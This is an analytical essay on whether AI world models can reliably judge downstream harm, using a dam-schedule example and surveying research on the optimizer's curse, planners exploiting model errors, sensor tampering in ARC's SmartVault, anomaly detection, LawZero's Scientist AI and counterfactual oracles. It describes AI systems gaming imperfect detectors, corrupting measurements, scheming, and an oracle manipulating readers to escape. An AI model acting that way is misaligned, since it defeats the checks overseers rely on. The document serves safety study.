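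The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 climate projection predicted around 50% more warming than occurred, largely because it assumed higher levels of methane and of the ozone-damaging gases that governments agreed to phase out. Given the actual gas levels, the model would have been about right, so its physics held up for thirty years even though its assumptions about human decisions were wrong. Global average temperature is also unusually easy to predict because local errors partly cancel out, and a projection that gets it right can still be wrong about rainfall in a particular valley.

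#### Nuclear accidents

The physics of nuclear plants is well understood, and engineers have built detailed fault trees for them. Severe accidents are so rare that engineers estimated their probability before many had happened. Many of their analyses put the chance of damage to a reactor's core between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year of operation. By the end of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and five had suffered severe meltdowns, a rate of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. One of the meltdowns was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

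Suvrat Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) concludes with very high confidence that the accident record rules out the industry's estimates. The strength of the case depends on the estimate. The record contains three accidents if Fukushima is counted as one. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 1 in 2,200. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 18%, so three accidents would not be very surprising. A single worldwide rate is also a crude summary, because the reactors differed in design and operators made improvements after each accident.

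The weak point at Fukushima was the assumption that separate faults are unrelated, not the equations for how a reactor core cools. One tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once, just as one storm can both delay a warning and flood the road.

### Predictions about people

Forecasters have good records on some human affairs, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, was 1%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

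Many of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to how worried they were about catastrophe. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July.

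The natural way to decide whose theory of catastrophe deserves more weight is to compare track records, but here they are too similar to settle the question. That may be because short-term and long-term questions require different skills, or because the short-term questions were too few or too easy to reveal a difference.

Language models have been catching up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that language models would match superforecasters around November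 2026.

Even a perfect tie would say little about chains of rare events, because the Brier score hardly registers the errors that matter there. Suppose four independent links each have a true probability of 10% and a forecaster says 5% for each. On average, this costs the forecaster

(0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025

per question, about an eighth of the gap between the superforecasters and the language model. But the forecaster's estimate for the whole chain is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000, when the truth is 1 in 10,000. An error too small to affect anyone's ranking has become a sixteenfold underestimate of the risk.

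#### Simulated respondents

A model might instead predict people by imitating them. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, now an old model, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. It did no worse on unpublished studies, which it could not have memorised. It tended to overestimate the size of effects.

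Predicting individuals is much harder. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave language models long records of real people's earlier answers and had the models imitate those people in 19 new studies. The imitations' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only about 0.2 on average. The imitations also varied less than the people did. This is a serious fault in a model of rare behaviour, because a safety analysis has to include cases such as an operator who does something strange during a flood.

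The model in the first study succeeded at predicting the average response of many people who read a short text and answered immediately. Such a model might predict how a town would respond to a flood warning, but the second result is more relevant to the repair crew.

### Errors over long rollouts

Judging downstream harm requires a series of predictions, each based on the one before. *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction in AI systems that generate video of what happens after a described action. Each system simulated the same nine actions in sequence, and the researchers scored how consistent the scene's content and style remained after each one.

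Consistency fell steadily in every system. The worst dropped from about 90% to 30%, losing around an eighth of what remained at each step, and most were below 75% by the fifth or sixth action. No system scored above 65% on either of the two overall measures of long rollouts. The best system, PAN, comes from the same team as the benchmark. It started slightly behind some others but declined much more slowly, so rapid decay isn't inevitable. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower decline to training that keeps neighbouring frames consistent.

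These scores measure whether a scene stays coherent, and keeping a scene coherent is easier than predicting what would happen. Chen and Zhu distinguish flaws of appearance, such as blurred textures, from violations of natural law, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A video of the reservoir could stay sharp and consistent for an hour while the water flowed at the wrong rate.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the predictions helped another AI model plan a robot's actions. With PAN, the planner completed 4 more of 15 household tasks, while the other world models changed the result by at most one task in either direction. On 47 simpler tabletop tasks, PAN added 11 successes, and the effects of the others ranged from one fewer success to five more. The samples are small, but the results suggest that convincing predictions often do little to improve decisions.

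Long rollouts are more informative for some physical systems than for others. No weather model can predict in September whether a storm will arrive on a particular day in November, because tiny errors in the starting state grow too quickly. Simulating thousands of possible autumns and counting the storms can still be useful, as long as the model produces storms about as often as they really occur. Chu and colleagues make a related distinction between physical predictions, which a calculation or a trusted simulator can often check, and scientific predictions, where people only partly know the mechanism and have to test the prediction by experiment. The flow through the gates is a physical prediction, while the hidden flaw in the foundation is closer to a scientific one.

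A rollout can also be wrong from the start if the model misjudges the present situation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that its Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A judge that made this mistake would predict no harm from an action, however accurately it predicted the later steps, because its rollout would start from a situation with nobody to harm.

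### Which links have earned trust

In the reservoir's chain, predictions of water flow are the most trustworthy, because the physical laws are known and hold beyond the range of past data, and engineers can check the results against measurements. Predictions of large storms are the next most trustworthy. Forecasts a few days ahead are now very good, even for many storms that break local records, if the model was trained on comparable storms from elsewhere. The yearly chance of a storm larger than any on record is less certain, and for that estimate a physics-based simulation deserves more trust than a model trained only on milder weather.

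A sticking gate is an ordinary engineering failure, so tests of many similar gates can give a trustworthy failure rate. Estimates of the chance that the gate sticks, the warning comes late and the road floods in the same storm are less trustworthy. The nuclear record suggests that experts who calculate the probability of such combinations tend to underestimate it.

Predictions of what the crew will do have earned little trust, as have predictions of any longer chain of human decisions, such as whether the company would restore the September inspection after a near miss. Some forecasters are good at short range, and language models can predict the average response in a survey, but nobody has shown that either ability carries over to predicting what a few people will do in an emergency they have never faced. If a world model reports one probability for the whole chain, readers can't tell which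 parts of the prediction deserve less trust. It would be more useful if it reported how much of its answer depended on the crew.

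## Whether predictions hold for outputs chosen to pass the check

A world model's errors can affect which schedules an AI assistant submits to a water company, whereas a weather model's errors don't affect which storms occur. Developers may train the assistant to produce schedules that the world model rates as safe, or the assistant may generate many schedules and submit the one with the best rating. Both methods favor schedules whose harm the model underestimates, so the company will receive more of them than it would if the ratings played no part in producing or choosing schedules.

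This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the assistant generates 1,000 schedules, and the dam has the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failing under each. On a logarithmic scale, the model's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The assistant submits the schedule with the lowest estimated risk. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the model understates the risk by about 3.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 1,700. The company sees an estimated risk of around 1 in 1.7 million.

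The same thing happens with a pass mark. If the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 years, all 1,000 schedules are too dangerous. The model correctly labels about 977 of them as too dangerous and passes the other 23 or so. Its accuracy on randomly chosen schedules would be nearly 98%, but it is wrong about every schedule the company might adopt, because the company would only adopt one that passes.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment. The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three equally good options, where the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the average disappointment is 0.85. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes this disappointment from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available.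 The water company's regret is zero because every schedule was equally risky, but adopting any of them is still a mistake.

Searching does help when the schedules' true risks differ. If those risks also vary with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the safest-looking of 1,000 schedules is typically about 200 times safer than average, though it looks almost 40,000 times safer.

Real errors also have causes, which makes them easier to find than random ones. A flood model that omits the access road will underestimate the risk of every schedule that relies on the repair crew. An assistant trained against that model would learn to propose those schedules because they keep getting good ratings.

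### How planners exploit a model's errors

Researchers met this problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan or practise. Early methods showed that agents could learn from simulated experience, but errors built up over long rollouts (sequences of simulated steps). MBPO, a 2019 method, therefore kept its rollouts short. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, are methods for agents that learn only from a fixed set of records. Such agents tend to choose actions that the records don't cover, because the model's predictions can be most optimistic where it has the least evidence.

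Another 2020 study found that a model's accuracy on recorded data does not always indicate how well an agent performs when it plans with the model. The researchers deliberately altered a model so that an agent using it became much worse at balancing a pole, but the model's score on held-out data did not fall.

*Towards Safe World Models*, the 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, covers this history and concludes that planners exploit model errors in the environments researchers have studied. The survey also warns that a model can be well calibrated on average (events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time) but badly calibrated on the plans a planner selects. Few of the experiments it covers measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the true risk of the plans chosen on that basis. There is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but little evidence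 about its size when the harm is rare and severe.

The survey found no established test for it and recommends one. Researchers would take a fixed set of plans, rate each with the world model, and evaluate the same plans in an independent simulator or a controlled trial. They would then calculate

regret = U(best plan) − U(plan the model chose),

where U is the value of a plan according to the independent reference. They would also count the dangerous plans among those the model rated highest. For the reservoir, engineers could compare the model's errors on the ten safest-looking schedules with its errors on ten random ones. The comparison would miss any danger that the reference simulator also left out.

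World models can make far more errors when somebody tries to cause them. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-based world models used to check agents' commands mispredicted in up to 95% of adversarial cases in some categories.

### Predicting the record instead of the harm

A model can also make accurate predictions about the wrong thing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an imaginary AI system called SmartVault. Developers train SmartVault to choose actions that leave a diamond appearing to be in its room. If somebody tampers with the sensors, a thief can take the diamond while every reading looks normal. The developers can't easily train the system to prevent this, because they have no examples of sophisticated tampering.

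ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why planning makes the problem worse. If corrupting the sensors is easier than protecting the diamond, a search for actions with good predicted readings will tend to find ways to corrupt them. Developers can improve the sensors each time they notice a trick, and the system may then work well for years, until the search finds a trick they don't notice.

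At the reservoir, this could happen without any tampering. Suppose the world model was trained on maintenance logs and predicts whether a faulty gate will be recorded by the end of October. Moving the inspection from September to November removes the main opportunity to record one before then. The model would correctly predict fewer recorded faults and rate the new schedule as safer, although the gates are just as likely to stick.

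Bengio and colleagues analyse the problem by comparing two theories that differ only in what an entry for harm means. It means that harm occurred under the first theory and that somebody recorded harm under the second. While the records are correct, both theories give the data the same probability, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. When a harmful event goes unrecorded, the data fit the second theory better, and the first, which developers want the guardrail to use, loses weight.

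Acting on the worst plausible theory offers some protection. As α, the cut-off for plausibility, approaches zero, the probability that the cautious set keeps both theories for as long as the recording process works approaches 1. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

This protection can disappear after one or two failures. Suppose the first theory has a posterior of one third and the second two thirds, and a gate then sticks while nobody is watching. Under the first theory, there was a 99% chance that the log would show an entry for harm. Under the second, the chance was 1%. The log shows nothing, so the odds against the first theory rise from 2 to 1 to 198 to 1, and its posterior falls to about 0.5%. That is low enough to drop it from the list if α is 0.01, while if α is 0.001 it stays on the list until a second failure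 like this one.

Real maintenance logs almost certainly contain failures of this kind, such as an entry that a contractor copied from the previous year. The condition is therefore more realistic for a new, closely watched recording system than for fifty years of paperwork. LawZero's later plan to treat log entries as claims that need explaining would address the problem more directly if it works.

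### Testing the proposed remedies

#### Pessimism about uncertain plans

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. A company with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would have to require an estimate below about 1 in 170 million to cover an average understatement of 3.2 orders of magnitude. It would then reject many safe schedules.

Smith and Winkler instead propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand and moves noisier estimates further. When the true risks and the errors vary equally, the adjustment halves each estimate's distance from the average on a logarithmic scale. The schedule that looked almost 40,000 times safer than average is then estimated to be about 200 times safer, which is right on average. But this works only if the analyst knows how much the errors and the true risks vary, and both are hard to learn for rare disasters because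 there are few outcomes.

MOPO and MOReL penalise plans more heavily where the model is uncertain. For the reservoir, this would sensibly penalise plans that take the lake to levels nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues note that the benefit depends on whether the uncertainty estimate captures the errors that affect decisions. The paper on COMBO, a later method, reports cases in which such estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. A flood model that omits the access road could be confident about every schedule, and then the penalty would have no effect. Too large a penalty can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would reduce the uncertainty.

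When the harm bounds from Bengio and colleagues hold, they hold for every action at once. Searching through a million schedules can't find one that breaks the bound, provided that the true theory is on the list and the calculation is exact. In practice a neural network would approximate the calculation, and a search could exploit its errors like any others. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

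#### Several independently built models

If three models make independent errors, the company can use the highest of their three risk estimates. A schedule then looks safe only if all three models underestimate its risk. In the example with 1,000 equally risky schedules, this reduces the average understatement for the chosen schedule from 3.2 orders of magnitude to about 1.4, or from a factor of 1,700 to about 25. It also makes a typical schedule look about seven times as dangerous as it is.

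This large improvement depends on the models' errors being independent. Suppose half of the variance in each model's error comes from a source they all share, such as the same gap in the flood records. Averaging any number of these models still leaves an understatement of about 2.3 orders of magnitude, because the search can exploit the shared part. Real models do share errors, as the AI weather models did on record-breaking events. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a safety filter can repeat a planner's mistake if both rely on the same corrupted camera feed or map.

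A company would therefore do better to combine different kinds of model than to add more of the same kind. It could also have a separate team list what might go wrong, since two models that both omit the road will both predict that the schedule is safe.

#### Keeping the judge out of training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post, argues that developers should use a detector to reject bad AI systems but not to train them. In its example, only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned system, one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned system pass.

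If developers include the test in training, the result will probably be a system that passes but still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. Training has removed the signs of misalignment and left the misalignment. Suppose they instead train without the test, discard any system that fails, and try another method. Then

P(aligned, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

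The post compares this to finding a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence works fairly well, but a poster offering a prize for the translation attracts people who look it up.

Repeated rejection is still a form of selection, but it preserves the test's measured error rates. It can't help when none of the candidates are good. In the reservoir example, all 1,000 schedules were too dangerous, so any that passed did so by mistake. The post acknowledges that if only 1% of systems are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less. Rejection also means training more systems. In the 10% example, only 18% of systems pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that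 passes.

The two uses are hard to keep apart in practice, because developers who see which systems fail will use that information to choose what to try next. This is a much weaker pressure than training directly on the test. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and argues that some are more useful in training and others as held-out tests.

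Training the assistant against the catastrophe detector, as ARC plans, can lower the estimated tail risk without removing the catastrophes that the detector misses. A second detector not used in training would give a better estimate, as long as it did not miss the same catastrophes.

#### Detecting outputs that only look benign

ARC hopes to strengthen an imperfect detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would examine the computation behind an output to tell whether the output is benign or the AI system only selected it to look benign. SmartVault's predictor could predict a normal picture of the diamond either because the diamond is there or because somebody has designed a false picture to look normal, and the method would compare these two reasons.

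ARC uses prime numbers to show how this could fail. If n is prime, then aⁿ − a is a multiple of n for every whole number a. Most other numbers fail this test for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a number picked at random from those that always pass is over 99% likely to be prime. But suppose somebody searches for a number above 3 that always passes and is also divisible by 3. No prime qualifies, so every number the search finds, starting with 561, is a Carmichael number that the test wrongly identifies as prime.

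Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians did not have them until the 1970s. An AI system might similarly learn a predictor that cannot distinguish a safe diamond from a faked picture, at a time when nobody has a method that can. ARC's post says its author knows of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms give the same result and no efficient test separates them. The author still gives only about a 20% chance that some general claim that such tests exist is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. If it is false, questioning the predictor or studying its inner workings might not help either, because there may be no efficient way to extract the difference.

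Experiments so far have used simpler methods. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that needs no examples of bad behaviour. It summarises a model's internal activity on trusted, easy cases and measures how far each new case lies from them:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the summary for the new case, μ is the average over the trusted cases, and Σ describes how the trusted cases vary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on models trained to behave normally in some situations and abnormally in others. Some detectors separated the two very well, but results varied greatly between models. Larger departures from normal behaviour were usually easier to detect. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares cases by how much they depend on the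 same learned parameters, and also needs a trusted set.

For the reservoir, the trusted set would be schedules that engineers know are safe. A detector based on it would probably flag many new schedules that are unusual but harmless, and these false alarms would spoil an estimate of tail risk. It could also miss the dangerous schedule, because training may have given the assistant a habit of postponing inspections. That habit would produce safe schedules in dry years and dangerous ones in wet years, so the assistant's computation may contain no anomaly. Examining the world model is more promising, because its prediction that the log will show no fault could be based either on sound gates or on the absence of an inspection.

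More measurements would make that difference easier to detect. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that real and faked good results may differ in structure when there are several measurements, whereas a single yes-or-no reading gives a detector too little information. The paper calls this view speculative. For a dam, records of the lake level, seepage and downstream flow should agree, so a fault in one would go unnoticed only if the others matched it.

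ARC's fallback is to make sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the intended task is easier. ARC worries that safety would then depend on defenders staying ahead of very capable systems. The method suits a dam better than most things, because a flooded town is very hard to hide. But a flood provides a reliable record only after the dam has failed, and the judge needs reliable records of the smaller faults that come first.

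## Whether a capable predictor of harm is itself dangerous

A judge can be dangerous even when its predictions are right. Someone who wanted to make a dam fail could use a model that predicts how dams fail. The model might also acquire goals during training, or change events through its published forecasts. If predicting human affairs takes general intelligence, developers may need a safe, powerful AI system before they can build the judge that is supposed to make such systems safe.

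### Asking for the worst instead of the best

Suppose the water company's world model estimates the chance of dam failure under each of 1,000 schedules. The company uses the estimates to choose a safe schedule, but anyone with access to them could use them to choose one of the most dangerous. Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that a toxicity predictor used in drug discovery to avoid toxic molecules could also be used to find them.

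People can use a predictor to plan even when nobody wants to do harm. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio explains that a user can ask an honest predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then take the most promising one. The predictor has no goal, but combined with this search it acts like an agent that has one. Bengio sees this as an opportunity, because LawZero hopes to build useful agents this way, with safety as part of the goal. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI by Bengio and others, warns that requests for plans could bring back the dangers the design is meant to avoid. If a goal is hard to achieve safely, the search may find a plan that exploits a loophole in the safety rule.

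Misuse also requires less accuracy than judging, so a predictor that fails as a judge could still be worth stealing. In the earlier example, only about 1 in 200 of the detector's flags was correct, which made it useless for measuring tail risk. But someone seeking a catastrophic output could search the flagged outputs, where catastrophic ones are about 5,000 times more common than in the full million.

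A predictor of harm is most dangerous where lack of knowledge is an attacker's main obstacle. It adds less danger at a dam, where engineers already know which water-release schedules are dangerous and an outsider who learned them would still need control of the gates. A separate predictor also adds less danger if capable AI agents are widely available, since agents that are good at pursuing long-term goals must already contain predictive models.

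#### What restrictions cost

The simplest protection is to limit who can use the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated, but they think a safe public version is feasible. Its users could ask only for facts, not how people or other agents would behave, because otherwise somebody could get around a refusal by asking what an expert chemist would do. A second copy of the system would estimate the harm from answering each question and block the dangerous ones.

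The ban on questions about behaviour rules out questions that matter for judging downstream harm. An outside engineer could ask how fast water flows through a half-open gate, but not whether the crew would set out at night. LawZero could allow questions about behaviour inside a guardrail that the public can't query, but independent experts couldn't then check the predictions there is least reason to trust.

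Developers could also build narrow predictors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using a powerful general system to train smaller ones that each cover only one field of science. A model of water and dam gates would be little help in planning other kinds of harm, but it would also miss the flooded roads and dead telephones that mattered at Noppikoski. The harm this kind of judge is meant to catch often crosses fields.

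A third restriction is to return only a label, without a probability or an explanation. This hides which schedule is the worst, but it also hides when a new schedule is safer than the old one if both exceed the limit. An attacker could still search for outputs labeled "catastrophic", so the developer would also have to cap the number of questions. At 100 questions a day, testing a million random outputs would take 27 years. The cap on questions would slow a crude search, although a skilled attacker wouldn't search at random. It would also prevent outsiders from estimating tail risk, which can take millions of labels.

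None of these restrictions protects against the people who control the predictor. Bengio tells Wiblin that his mathematical guarantees do not cover bad people using the AI, and that somebody could remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to avoid loss of control. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a predictor, but it gives those who keep access an advantage over everyone else. Bengio proposes a political solution in which countries agree not to use advanced AI to dominate others and no single party controls it.

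### Whether a predictor can acquire goals

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. This becomes a problem if developers reward it for what happens afterwards. Suppose a manager asks, before a storm, how likely the repair crew is to reach the dam. If the forecast is 80%, the manager sends the crew, and it arrives 80% of the time. If the forecast is 0%, the manager sends everyone home and nobody arrives. Both forecasts are correct once the manager has read them. But on the Brier score, where lower is better, the 80% forecast averages

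0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16,

and the 0% forecast gets a perfect 0. A developer who kept whichever predictor scored best in use would be selecting for forecasts that leave the dam without a crew.

LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio gives two conditions. During training, the predictor must not learn from the results of its own interactions with the world. It must also not be rewarded for effects that it merely anticipates, such as persuading engineers to give it more computing power. The 2026 paper also rules out choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how well they did after release. Developers may still train a predictor to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and may add records of what happened after its release to the data for a later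 predictor.

Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry under swaps of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike, so it cannot favour one future over another that was equally probable. In their example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

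The paper leaves open how much protection this gives in realistic cases. Bengio and colleagues say this depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. A dam holding and a dam failing, for example, are not symmetric outcomes, because the evidence makes one much more likely and their effects differ.

Some people doubt that avoiding bad rewards is enough to make a predictor safe. The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a good predictor is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their effects. A commenter objects that developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than confining a scheming agent and ordering it to predict. The reply is that the model that fits best may still be a consequentialist, because such systems are more general than collections of rules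 of thumb. This argument shows why a harmless training objective doesn't guarantee a harmless predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find a consequentialist.

#### The bound on dangerous predictors

LawZero's main theorem concerns how likely training is to find one. Designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the failure of the dam. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. The theorem uses two quantities:

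- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose there are two bands, with dangerous shares of 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 1 billion before training, and training multiplies each share by at most 1,000. After training, the shares are at most 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million. Whichever band the predictor ends up in, the chance that it is dangerous is at most 1 in 1 million, which is C_bad × R_shell. The full proof extends this calculation to any number of bands.

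The proof is sound, but its practical value depends on numbers nobody has measured. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if training multiplies the dangerous share in each band by at most C_bad. | Proved |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant. | Proved |
| Training cannot greatly increase the dangerous share. | Assumed, with an informal argument that nothing in training rewards danger |
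| Dangerous predictors are extremely rare in every band before training. | Conjectured, with an informal argument from geometry |
| A guardrail using the ideal posterior keeps the total risk from a whole series of answers within the limit. | Assumed, to be checked for each use |
| Misuse, honest mistakes, and agents built on the predictor are safe. | Outside the argument |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, acknowledges these exclusions and calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for the danger of hidden goals but not for misuse, because a more accurate predictor is more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

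#### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compares making all those errors by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If about 1 move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper applies this reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

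This figure is so small because it assumes that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues say that it is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network applies the same learned patterns to many questions, so a single fault can cause thousands of errors. If 1 predictor in 1,000 underestimates harm that builds up slowly over a long conversation, that predictor might approve all 10,000 replies, and the dangerous share would be about 1 in 1,000. The reservoir's fault tree had the same weakness, because one storm could both delay the warning and block the road. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways for networks to vary.

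The result of a counting argument also depends on what people count. LawZero counts patterns of answers and finds that dangerous systems are rare. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises an argument that counts goals instead and reaches the opposite conclusion. In that argument, most possible systems are schemers (AI systems that hide their aims) because schemers can have almost any goal, while non-schemers need fairly specific ones. LawZero's argument is better because C_bad explicitly allows for the effect of training, but a count of possible systems can't establish how large that effect is.

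Bengio and colleagues propose a test in which researchers train many predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, as they acknowledge. If 1,000 independently trained predictors all seemed safe, researchers could use the 3/n rule to rule out only a dangerous share above 0.3%, and only if they could recognise a dangerous predictor.

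The paper also has a fallback argument that doesn't use C_bad or R_shell. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so it will be safe if the ideal posterior is safe behind its guardrail. But training always stops before the predictor reaches that limit, so the argument gives no assurance about predictors trained in practice.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

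Even if a predictor has no goals, publishing its forecasts can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a dam has a 40% chance of failing this autumn if nobody acts. If the operators read a forecast above 10%, they lower the lake, and the risk falls to 1%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 10% brings the risk down to 1% and any other forecast leaves it at 40%.

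Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. Accuracy after publication is the wrong aim here, because the 40% forecast is the one that saves the town. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that people who ask an AI system about future risks want its answers to become "self-negating prophecies".

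#### Oracles that predict as if nobody will read the answer

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about it: that it is extremely intelligent, wants to escape and could write an answer that would persuade somebody to release it. Their counterfactual oracle removes the motive. Occasionally, and at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The oracle's reward is

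R = I × S,

where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it. An answer that people read can never earn a reward, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which at the dam is 40%.

But this requires hiding some real warnings. If the company hides 1 in 100 warnings and the dam would fail in 40% of those cases, each warning carries a 0.4% chance of a disaster the company could have prevented, which is 400 times a limit of 1 in 100,000. The company also can't ask a second oracle when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

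*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that plans in an imagined world where users always see a blank screen, so no one has to hide its real answers. The training data contain no blank screens, so the system has to infer what people would do if they saw one. One suggestion is to use occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the danger as a blank screen would. In the dam example, the system might use weeks when the operators asked only about electricity demand.

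Armstrong and O'Rourke also measured what ignoring its own influence costs an oracle in accuracy. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 was therefore forecast to make 6 and actually made

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

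The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but stayed above zero for those that people read. A forecast that accounted for its own effect would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would raise the company's profit by 75%. In this example, the more accurate forecast also has more influence on the outcome.

#### Treating an answer as an action

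Fornasiere and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. A predictor that ignores its own effects will make systematic errors, while one that takes them into account may have an incentive to make its forecasts come true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, then having a second copy check whether releasing it would do harm. The 2026 design treats the release of an answer as an intervention, an action that can change the future but is not evidence about the past. The surrounding software then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

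q = probability of the event if the system releases q.

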